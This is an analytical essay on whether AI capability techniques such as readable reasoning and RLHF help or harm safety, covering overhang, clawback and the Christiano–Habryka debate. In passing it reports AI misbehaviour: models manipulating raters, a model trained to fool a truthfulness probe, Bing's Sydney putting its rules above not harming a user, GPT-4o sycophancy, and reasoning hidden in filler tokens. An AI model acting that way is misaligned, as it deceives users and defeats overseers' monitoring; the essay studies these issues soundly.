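Even if developers are bound to reach a capability, they might reach it by different methods. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have run on natural gas but mostly run on electricity because of the electric power industry's influence. Either kind keeps food cold, so most users would hardly notice the difference. But a technique's safety multiplier depends on the method, and it can differ greatly between two methods that produce the same capability.

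The safety benefit of trained reasoning depends on the model working in language that people can read. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Another laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with irrelevant text and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. These are narrow laboratory results, and neither shows that a general-purpose system could work this way. Still, they make it plausible that developers who had not adopted readable reasoning could have got some of the same gain from extra computation that no one could monitor. This supports giving the substitute no safety benefit in the worked example.

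Another argument is that developers converge on similar methods. Clancy points out that the space of possible technologies, however large, matters less if only a small part of it is useful, and that human inventors can survey it far better than biological evolution can. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so getting them to reason in text was an easy place to start. On this argument, a rival to OpenAI would probably have arrived at readable reasoning too, and the technique would deserve less credit for its safety benefit.

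### Why the estimate is easy to get wrong

A laboratory can correct a bad guess about a compute-matched control by training a second model, but nobody can rerun 2025 to see what developers would have done without the technique. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay sympathetic to the idea that technology follows a fixed path, concedes that proving inevitability would require rerunning history and getting the same inventions in the same order.

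Hindsight makes discoveries look easier than they were. The same essay cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Historians compiled that list knowing that the light bulb had succeeded, and they had no reason to search as hard for forerunners of devices that failed. The forum post about adding up lists with GPT-3 has also been singled out in hindsight. According to a later comment on the post, *The Atlantic* covered it in 2026 as an early example of AI reasoning, but in 2020 it was one of many odd experiments with a new model, and few people could have said which would matter.

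Useful techniques that nobody has found are missing from the record. A list of simultaneous inventions would not include an easy, valuable method that developers overlooked for ten years, so the record makes progress look more reliable than it is. The record also has the opposite bias, because a rival who was a month from success usually drops the work when someone else announces first, and may leave nothing for historians to count. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

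The choice of historical cases adds to the problem. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas asks which episodes are valid evidence about the future of technology. Counting only industrial societies with competing firms turns up a lot of simultaneous invention, but including the Incas and the Romans adds long gaps. AI laboratories in 2026 have far more in common with the industrial societies, which is a reason to expect shorter delays than Drago's ancient examples suggest, though it doesn't help us choose between an estimate of four months and one of eight.

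That difference is large enough to decide cases like the worked example, where the expected effect is close to zero. An honest estimate there would probably range from about −0.3 to +0.4 points, with the sign unknown. Researchers could make such estimates easier to check by writing down their probabilities before a technique's release, when they don't yet know who will copy it or how quickly. They could also state the break-even point, for example that the technique helps if the chance of an unsafe substitute is above about 34%. Others can argue about that claim, and it is more useful than a single expected value of 0.04 points.

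Some techniques are much easier to judge. If every plausible substitute is riskier and less capable than existing methods plus the technique, and rivals would have adopted one immediately, then introducing the technique lowers risk regardless of the exact probabilities. If developers would instead have kept using existing methods for years, laboratory experiments at equal compute can provide most of the evidence needed.

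## How faster progress now changes the time available later

The worked example of a rival who catches up in a few months covered only one year, which is too short to show a technique's full effect. A technique that brings capability forward today may use up easy improvements that developers would otherwise have made in a rush some years later. Progress would then be slower in those later years, and people working on safety would regain some of the time they lost. A trajectory-matched comparison has to continue until systems reach the level of capability that worries us in order to count that time.

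Suppose developers would need 700 days to build systems that automate most programming, and another 365 days to go from there to systems that could cause a catastrophe. A technique shortens the first stage by 100 days but lengthens the second by 50, because fewer easy gains remain. Dangerous systems then arrive after 1,015 days instead of 1,065, but researchers have 415 days instead of 365 to work with systems that automate most programming. Whether this improves safety depends on how much more useful a day of research is in the second stage than in the first.

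### Overhang and clawback

Overhang means unrealised capability gains that developers could later obtain quickly and cheaply. The term originally had a narrower meaning. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses it for a situation where there are already enough computers to run many powerful AI systems when someone writes the software. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses it to mean that leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable, especially by using more training compute, if they wanted to and were allowed to. A neglected technique can also create an overhang, without a ban or any spare computers.

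In 2023, Paul Christiano thought language model agents might be such a case. Developers were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, a small extra investment in agents could later improve performance a lot. Working on agents early would use up some of those gains before that investment was made.

Clawback (c) is the number of days by which later progress slows for each day by which it speeds up now. It is 0.5 in the example above, since 50 of the 100 days come back. Christiano's guess for agents was also 0.5, and he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day while AI systems are very powerful would be about twice as useful for safety as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. If v is the worth of a later day relative to a present one, then

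net value of one day's acceleration = −1 + c·v

The unit is one present day of safety work. Christiano's central figures give −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the acceleration has no net benefit or harm. The table shows how the result changes within his range and slightly beyond it.

| c | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
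| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Acceleration breaks even when c = 1/v. If later days are worth no more than present ones, acceleration is harmful for any c below 1. The formula covers only time, so it leaves out any safety multiplier, such as one based on Christiano's separate argument that agents are a safer way to reach a given capability.

The row for c = −0.3 is there because Christiano pointed out that c must average zero over all forms of progress. Speeding up everything by a day, including chip production and the training of new researchers, moves the whole future forward by a day, and no time is regained later. If c is positive for some kinds of progress, it must be negative for others. He expected it to be positive for software and for investment in machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of compute. So clawback can't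 justify faster progress in general, and can only favour work that gets less attention now than it will get later.

Multiplying two best guesses can also mislead. Suppose there is an even chance that c is 0.8 and v is 3, or that c is 0.2 and v is 1. The averages are Christiano's 0.5 and 2, but the expected net value is +0.3 instead of zero, because the high values occur together. This correlation is plausible, because if dangerous AI is very close, there is little time for progress to slow down again or for safety research to become more productive. Christiano made a similar point when he said that current progress could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI was very near.

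### Do neglected gains arrive in a rush?

Growing compute is one reason to expect a rush. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development while their stock of chips keeps growing. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped advancing. After 24 months of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, even though the capability gap is the same. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

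We can calculate a clawback from the same scenario. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. At full speed, developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists. If a laboratory stops capability research for the first 12 months, it resumes with four times the compute and does research twice as fast. It then needs about 11.2 months instead of 18, so the pause delays AI that surpasses human scientists by only 5.2 months. Faster research recovers the other 6.8 months of the pause, which is a clawback of about 0.56.

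For a single day gained or lost at the start, the rule in this model is

c = 1 − 1/R

where R is the factor by which growing compute speeds up research between now and the end. Here R is about 2.8 and c is about 0.65. An improvement that takes a day of research now would take only about a third of a day at the end, so having it early brings the end forward by only a third of a day. Help from AI itself doesn't count towards R, because a more capable system today would also speed up all the research that follows. Christiano came to a similar conclusion about AI labour, which he thought would make later time more valuable but also harder to get back.

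This calculation assumes that compute grows at the same rate regardless of capability, but good results attract money. *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways in which AI progress leads to more progress: AI tools speed up research, products bring in revenue, exciting results attract investors and talented staff, and developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one. Frightening capabilities could slow progress by provoking regulation, but AI Impacts expects the overall effect to be faster progress.

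Both effects contribute to c. If using up easy gains slows later progress by 0.6 days, but the investment attracted by faster progress now speeds it up by 0.4 days, c is only 0.2. With v at 2, the net value is then −0.6. Christiano had heard the argument that acceleration builds momentum and so leads to further acceleration, but thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI supported the opposite conclusion. He did not publish a calculation that would let others check this.

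Critics of his view also questioned whether the field would have made the same gains later. They argued that GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew researchers who might otherwise have combined smaller, specialised models towards ever larger general-purpose ones. If the critics are right, an early success can change which techniques developers pursue as well as when, and slower progress later wouldn't undo the change in techniques.

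### What other technologies show

There is little historical evidence of technologies catching up quickly after a delay. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports finding no good example in several hundred graphs. The search was for a steady trend, an interruption from outside, and then a burst of growth back to the trend, driven by inputs that had kept improving.

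Among the technologies whose progress was interrupted from outside, the land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and record speeds rose very rapidly over the next two years but did not quite return to the pre-war trend. Optical cables fully caught up after a pause, but that pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three separate changes at once.

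Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety regulation reversed the trend. If the old trend had continued, nuclear power would now be a million times cheaper, whereas its advocates hope for a tenfold fall in cost if governments relax the rules. In the comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, one reader argued that nuclear power does have an overhang, because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that are mostly unused. The reader expected looser rules to bring slow growth at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and faster growth afterwards.

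These cases are only indirect evidence about capability techniques. AI Impacts suggests that catch-up is rare after bans because bans tend to last, drive away investors and students, and reduce demand for the inputs. None of this happens when a technique is undiscovered, since the rest of the field keeps its money, staff and chips. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog adds that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper. So c could be well above zero for a neglected technique even if overhang after a ban is rare. As another commenter suggested, a better test might be products whose main input suddenly became cheap when a patent expired.

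Even where an overhang exists, one technique may remove little of it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, compares a modern data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who uses about as much power as a large light bulb. If AI can become anywhere near as efficient as a brain, developers could make many easy improvements today and still have many left for later.

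### Is later time worth more?

Christiano expected technical work on risk to grow radically as systems became dangerous, and he expected researchers to be able to study failures in systems much closer to the ones that matter. He thought the difference between earlier and later time was even larger for policy. One extra day in 2023 seemed to him far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. *Cruxes for overhang* agrees that time is more valuable near the end, when it is clearer what powerful models look like.

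Who gets the time also matters. The essay *Slowing AI* points out that leading laboratories can use up their lead only once. A technique that spreads quickly to rivals may shorten that lead, leaving the leaders less time to slow down when it would help most.

More recent work suggests that v could be below 1, at least late in development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what a month's pause is worth at different points in the same 18-month scenario. Safety knowledge gained in that month protects against all the danger still to come, but people also spend the month exposed to the current system. The value of a month is

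m′·A − w

where m′ is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. It falls over time and becomes negative after 15.9 months, when the current system is already very dangerous and little of the total hazard lies ahead.

With the same parameters, a month at the halfway point in capability, which comes after about 15 months, is worth about 0.036. That is less than a third of what a month at the start is worth, so v is about 0.3. For v to reach 2, safety research at the halfway point would need to be about 3.2 times as productive as at the start. Gan accepts that stronger models could make later research more productive and reverse the ranking. The comparison begins when AI already automates coding, so even its earliest months would have counted as later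 time in Christiano's estimate. It therefore can't be used to compare 2023 with that period.

A 2026 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong examined 521 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. A language model could score 477 of them for how much their main result depended on frontier models, meaning the most capable available at the time. Only 2.7% of those required a frontier model, while 32.9% benefited from more capable models without depending on them, and 64.4% needed only weaker models or none at all.

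The most cited quarter of papers depended more on capable models, with 7.3% requiring frontier models and 47.9% benefiting from stronger ones. All 43 theory papers needed only weaker models or none, while research on controlling and monitoring AI had the largest share that required frontier models, at 8.9%. When the analyst scored ten papers by hand, the language model's scores matched on only five and were one step away on a four-step scale for the rest.

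This weakens the claim that safety researchers must wait for the next generation of models. But a model behind the frontier in 2025 could still be far ahead of anything available in 2020, so we can't tell from the scores how much of this work would have been possible years earlier. Between 2019–2022 and 2023, the share of work that needed only weaker models or none fell from 88.0% to 61.3%, perhaps because capable chat models had given researchers something new to study. The analysis also left out unpublished work in the laboratories and did not measure how much a day of research reduced risk, which is what v requires.

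### Work that has to happen in sequence

Nate Soares of MIRI objected to a common defence of capability research, that it is good on balance because "it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities". He imagines that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can do at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

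The longest pieces of work take 25 years, so there is just enough time to finish them if AGI is 26 years away. Suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of divisible work at once but brings AGI forward by two years. Only 24 years then remain, which is too short for the longest pieces, even though the project completes 4.5 times the 200 person-years of work that the field's 100 researchers would do in two years. No ratio of alignment progress to capability progress can show this shortfall, because it adds together divisible work and work that can't be divided, and neither can replace the other.

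Soares thinks that the work of observing how AI systems behave can mostly be split among people working in parallel, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds mostly has to happen in sequence. He compares this conceptual work to developing general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have done without years of concentrated thought. Sometimes a new generation has to grow up with an inadequate theory before someone can replace it.

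Clawback recovers some of the lost time, but may not recover enough. If c is 0.5, one of the two lost years comes back, leaving exactly 25. If c is 0.2, only 24.4 years remain and the work fails. A year that a theorist spends on a long problem counts the same whenever it comes, so v is 1. Acceleration therefore causes a net loss of time whenever c is below 1. That could change if AI systems learned to do the theoretical work much faster than people, but researchers would then have to trust them with part of the alignment problem before it was solved.

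A critic in a related forum discussion replied that Soares had not given real evidence that alignment research is sequential while capability research is divisible. The critic preferred to estimate the harm. Suppose safety researchers are 1% to 10% as numerous as AI researchers overall, and speed up capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. If a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good, the harm comes to between 1% and 10% of the benefit. This estimate is useful for choosing among ordinary projects, but it treats all months of safety research as interchangeable, and Soares denies that they are.

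The sharp cut-off in his example also depends on the figures being so close. If AGI were ten years away and some alignment work needed 25, that work would fail with or without the technique. In practice, nobody knows either number. Suppose the time available minus the time needed is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10 years. Losing a year then raises the chance of running out of time from 50% to 55%. This is a serious harm, but we can weigh it against other benefits.

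### Is clawback higher or lower than in 2023?

For language model agents, c has probably fallen. Christiano's estimate depended on agents receiving little investment, but developers now train their models specifically for agent software. A small improvement to agents in 2026 is therefore less likely to be one that the field would otherwise not have made for years.

Trained reasoning shows how quickly developers can use up a neglected gain. Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap for the first reasoning models but probably expensive by the time of Grok 4, ten months after o1-preview. If someone had made the method work in 2022, some of the cheap gains would have come then, and progress in 2025 might have been slower. That suggests a positive clawback for reasoning, though earlier success might also have attracted investment sooner.

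The outlook for compute affects c in two opposite ways. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, so does this length. In an illustrative scenario based on OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

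Slower compute growth means a smaller R. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, clawback over the same 18 months would fall from about 0.65 to 0.41. But early acceleration might help cause the slowdown. Christiano argued that if laboratories bought all the available chips in 2023, they would get an immediate boost, but the next would have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. A technique that leads investors to spend the same money sooner slows later progress and raises c, while one that leads them to spend more in total lowers c. We can't tell which is happening from spending forecasts alone.

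There is better reason to think v was above 1 for someone looking ahead from 2023. According to Gan, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But Amodei leads a company that builds these models, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

A steady trend in capability doesn't determine c. Progress may follow an underlying path, so that an early advance brings a later lull and c is near 1, or each advance may add to whatever comes next, so that the lead is permanent and c is near 0. A researcher at AI Impacts told Christiano about preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies in which large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. That supports a low c, but the dataset was small and the researcher said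 the statistics were not remotely rigorous.

The most informative evidence would come from seeing whether progress fell back to its old trend or stayed ahead of it after a large, unexpected advance. Reasoning models were such an advance, but spending on compute, training data and agent software changed in the same years. We can't separate their effects without knowing how fast AI would have improved if reasoning models had arrived later.

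## The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

Safety researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a first step towards AI systems that do what people want. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which drew a lot of money and attention to AI. In early 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who both worry about catastrophic risk from AI, argued about whether the research had done harm. Christiano, who had led some of it, still thought it worthwhile. Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, thought Christiano was badly underestimating how much it had sped up the race to build powerful AI. Much of their disagreement was about what would have happened without the technique.

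### How the technique works

After its initial training, a language model continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or add more questions, since both are common on the web. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning it on good answers that people have written. This is called imitation learning or supervised fine-tuning.

RLHF adds three steps. The model first writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one. Picking an answer is usually quicker than writing one, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written.

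Developers then train a reward model on many such choices. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict people's choices by the rule

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A leads by one point, its chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two points, it is about 88%.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often one called PPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers typically maximise

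r − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where β sets how strongly training resists change. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, which limits how far it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Imitation shows a model only good answers. In RLHF, the model also produces bad answers and gets low scores for them. One participant in the 2023 discussion guessed that RLHF therefore improves good answers modestly but does more to prevent terrible ones, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product.

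### Why safety researchers wanted it

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) explains the motive for developing RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate what a model does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected basic versions to run into trouble eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it could do irreversible damage. He hoped more advanced methods would fix this, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, but those methods also learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to considered such learning impractical, so they had no interest in the harder problems that would follow.

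At OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who also saw RLHF as a step towards debate, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Other colleagues later made the method usable in OpenAI's products.

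### Christiano's defence, sorted by baseline

One of Christiano's arguments resembles a capability-matched comparison but holds usefulness fixed instead of capability. Critics argued that RLHF was less safe than imitation because a model that imitates human text stays close to what people might write, while RLHF pushes it away unpredictably. Christiano thought their claim was probably false for equally useful models, though he was uncertain. He suspected that the differences were small and that only experiments could settle the matter.

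In the comments, he added that most of the changes that worried the critics also appear after supervised fine-tuning. Getting very difficult work out of a pure imitator might require asking it for text written by a future superhuman AI, which he considered far more dangerous than imitating human demonstrators. But he agreed with the worry that models trained with RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even by manipulating the raters.

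A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* described two models with practically identical outputs. Developers trained the first by rewarding it whenever a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal state, indicated that it was being truthful. They trained the second only to copy the first one's answers. The first may have learned to fool the probe, while the second had no reason to. The first could therefore be harder to inspect, even if the two matched perfectly on any test of their answers.

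Comparing RLHF with an equally useful baseline probably favours RLHF. A model trained only by imitation has to make up for its less helpful answers, for example by starting from a larger and more capable base model. That baseline then has more raw capability than the RLHF model and could do more harm if it behaves badly.

Christiano's second argument was that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' income, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could handle the obvious problems. He expected it to become more important, but by then other people would be increasingly likely to use it anyway. His team had started before there was much commercial reason to, and he thought this was still valuable because work on the harder problems could begin sooner.

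He also conceded that starting early had helped less than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with a small version of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models.

His third argument is that avoiding RLHF would have left an overhang. People would have underestimated language models for longer, slowing progress until they realized their mistake and spending rose abruptly. He expected this later speed-up to cancel most of the time gained by avoiding RLHF. He would rather the first transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room for a sudden increase.

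### Habryka's case that RLHF made the difference

Habryka replied that ChatGPT had just shown how valuable RLHF was. He thought it was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. He said a year and a half had passed between the two releases, which he took as evidence that nobody else was about to do the same. The gap was about two and a half years, from May 2020 to November 2022, which strengthens his argument.

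Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a lot in that time. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was designed for conversation, was easy for anyone to try, and appeared when few people knew how good language models had become. OpenAI had already offered developers a version of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions, but it attracted far less attention.

The most direct evidence came from comparing two OpenAI models. To make text-davinci-002, OpenAI had people rate a model's answers and trained the model to imitate the best ones. To make text-davinci-003, it used PPO to train against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement, but a commenter who had tested the older model in conversation found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method, since OpenAI may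 have trained the two models on different data.

The comparison also depends on what counts as RLHF. Some people use the term only for training against a reward model, in which case text-davinci-002 represents the substitute, and a good one. Others include any training on answers that people have rated. By that definition, both models use RLHF, so comparing them doesn't show how OpenAI would have managed without it.

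Habryka thought a chatbot trained by imitation would have been a poor substitute for ChatGPT. He thought that writing enough good example conversations would have been laborious, and that imitation would have made it harder to stop the model from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed because their models were much weaker. He thought a ChatGPT trained on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and Habryka identified this as the likely crux of their disagreement.

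Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if persuaded that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano or his colleagues. He excluded Anthropic's team because many of the company's staff had come from OpenAI.

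An MIT report, *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), lists DeepMind's Sparrow, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as prominent uses of the technique. Although DeepMind announced Sparrow two months before ChatGPT, it doesn't seem to be the example Habryka wanted, because all three systems came from the same small group of people. Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI, and researchers from both companies had written the original 2017 paper together.

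That supports Habryka's claim about independence, but it doesn't show that others would have failed to invent the method themselves, because they had little reason to reinvent one that was already published. Several groups developed supervised ways of training models to follow instructions around the time OpenAI made InstructGPT, so the substitute Christiano had in mind was widely available.

### What the estimates measure

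| Estimate | Whose | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Habryka | Extra investment in AI because of ChatGPT |
| 8–16 weeks | Habryka | How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT |
| 1–4 weeks | Christiano | How much later AGI would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT |
| A few days | Christiano | How much his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward |

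Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He thought this could vary by about half depending on conditions, and that products accounted for about half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. For his figure of $10 billion to be right, ChatGPT had to account for 8–20% of that product-driven variation. Another commenter thought the totals were too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them.

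Christiano at first called the $10 billion unreasonable, but he had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment. Once he saw Habryka's total, he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2–5%. He guessed this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. His range of one to four weeks covers all the effects of the release.

Habryka expected this money to speed up AGI three to five times as much as other spending on AI, because more of it would go to companies trying to build AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka reached 8 to 16 weeks by also allowing for further investment and for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. He was at least as worried that Google and Microsoft would now compete to build AGI, and he thought this competition would also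 make regulation harder.

None of the four figures measures the effect of RLHF alone. If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, Habryka's estimate implies at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought supervised training would have had nearly the same effect, so his estimate for RLHF alone should be close to zero. The "few days" also include his early work on training language models. He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and 0.3% of four years is about four days. He thought the strongest argument that his work had done harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all, with or without RLHF.

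The release of GPT-4 gives a rough check on the larger estimate. Christiano thought people would have realised how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out, at the latest. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT surprised almost everyone, while people who followed AI had known for at least a year that GPT-4 was coming. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought that rush forward by about 15 weeks. AGI would have moved by less, because investing 15 weeks earlier doesn't produce chip factories and trained researchers a full 15 weeks earlier. The upper end of Habryka's range is therefore right only if ChatGPT had lasting effects that GPT-4 would not have had.

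But GPT-4 can't show what would have happened without RLHF, because OpenAI spent about six months fine-tuning it with human feedback. It is a better control for the decision to release ChatGPT than for RLHF itself.

### Sydney and the next-best method

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* reports that Microsoft would not name the model behind it and said only that it was more advanced than the one in ChatGPT. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, soon became notorious. *AI #1*, a newsletter, reports that it told a user who had published its rules that those rules mattered more than not harming him.

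*I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes Gwern's suggestion that Microsoft had an early copy of GPT-4 but not OpenAI's human feedback data, and hurriedly fine-tuned the model on sample dialogues to launch before Google. This would explain why Sydney often repeated itself, as models without RLHF tend to, and why its behaviour got steadily worse once a conversation had gone wrong.

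Habryka took this as evidence about the substitute for RLHF. If Gwern was right, Microsoft had spent a few months using the best available alternative and ended up with a product Habryka called "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it, and he offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave failures much worse than ChatGPT's.

Another commenter objected that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Neither text-davinci-002 nor LaMDA, a Google chatbot from early 2022, had the same problem with repetition, although their developers had not used RLHF in the narrow sense. Habryka thought poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical.

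Unlike ChatGPT, Sydney could search the web, and users planted text online to influence its answers. It probably also had a larger base model, and *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023) raises the possibility that this kind of failure is harder to remove from larger models. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of Sydney's behaviour was due to the lack of RLHF.

Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4. Gwern considered his whole hypothesis confirmed, but the announcement established only which model Microsoft had used. Later press reports conflict about the training. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce bizarre answers. The *New Yorker* reported that Microsoft did use RLHF, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers. Gwern suspected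 that this work took place after the launch and that the magazine had confused the order of events. His explanation fits Sydney's behaviour but is unconfirmed.

Calling Sydney unviable was also too strong. Microsoft kept the service running by limiting the length of conversations, a crude but workable fix. If Gwern was right about the training, Sydney shows that hurried imitation produced a much worse chatbot than careful RLHF, but it is little evidence of what a laboratory could have achieved by putting the same care into imitation.

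Sydney may be more informative about timing. Microsoft was already testing an early version of the search chatbot with some users in India in late November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT's success made the project far more urgent. Without ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a huge audience might have been something like Sydney, perhaps only a few months later. Many people would then have learned what language models could do from a less safe product, and they might have been more inclined to support regulation.

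### What has happened to human feedback since

Developers have replaced some of the human judgements. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, a model uses written principles to judge which of two answers is less harmful, while people still judge which is more helpful. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, teaches reasoning models safety rules and trains them to think about those rules before answering. Christiano recalled that his team had already discussed using a model's predictions of human judgements instead of collecting new ones.

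Some of these methods still depend on the basic design of RLHF. Constitutional AI keeps the reward model and the reinforcement learning but has an AI model do some of the judging. It shows that human judgements are partly replaceable, but not whether another laboratory would have invented the rest of RLHF.

Reasoning models weaken the link between human feedback and capability. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, much of the reinforcement learning used mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek used reward models based on preferences mainly in a later stage, to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Human comparisons therefore contributed little to the gains in reasoning, though the software and experience that OpenAI's early RLHF teams built up in applying reinforcement learning to language models may have contributed more. The estimates from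 2023 didn't include this contribution, and if it was large, Christiano's estimate of a few days is too low.

The best-known failure of human feedback is sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model was flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. So RLHF can reduce sycophancy or make it worse, depending on whose judgements it uses and how developers combine them. This agrees with the 2026 finding that safety training can reduce or increase harmful behaviour.

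Training a model to imitate highly rated answers does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. In a 2023 test of OpenAI's older models, some models trained on human ratings were sycophantic, including ones that only imitated highly rated answers, but none of the base models were. If people rate flattery highly, a model can learn it through either imitation or reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's tests, however, large base models showed much the same worrying behaviours as models trained with RLHF, so human ratings may not be the only cause.

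### The verdict on each baseline

At equal compute, the verdict on RLHF depends on how we measure capability. InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain was more than 3,900 when people judged the answers and zero on many standard tests. If risk depends on what the standard tests measure, RLHF lowers it whenever the safety multiplier is below 1, which seems likely for everyday harms such as abusive answers. But if risk depends on how useful people find the system, a gain of 3,900 raises it about twelvefold on the fictional curve from the worked calculation, and the multiplier would have to be below about 0.08 to offset this. Christiano thought RLHF doesn't increase the capabilities most relevant to risk, which would make it beneficial on this comparison. Researchers could overturn this conclusion by showing that RLHF makes a model much better at dangerous tasks than the same base model with careful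 prompting.

RLHF is probably about as safe as training a model to imitate highly rated answers, when the resulting models are equally useful. It may be somewhat safer than getting the same usefulness from a stronger base model. This assessment would change if an experiment compared equally useful models trained by RLHF and by imitation, and the RLHF models were much more likely to deceive their overseers.

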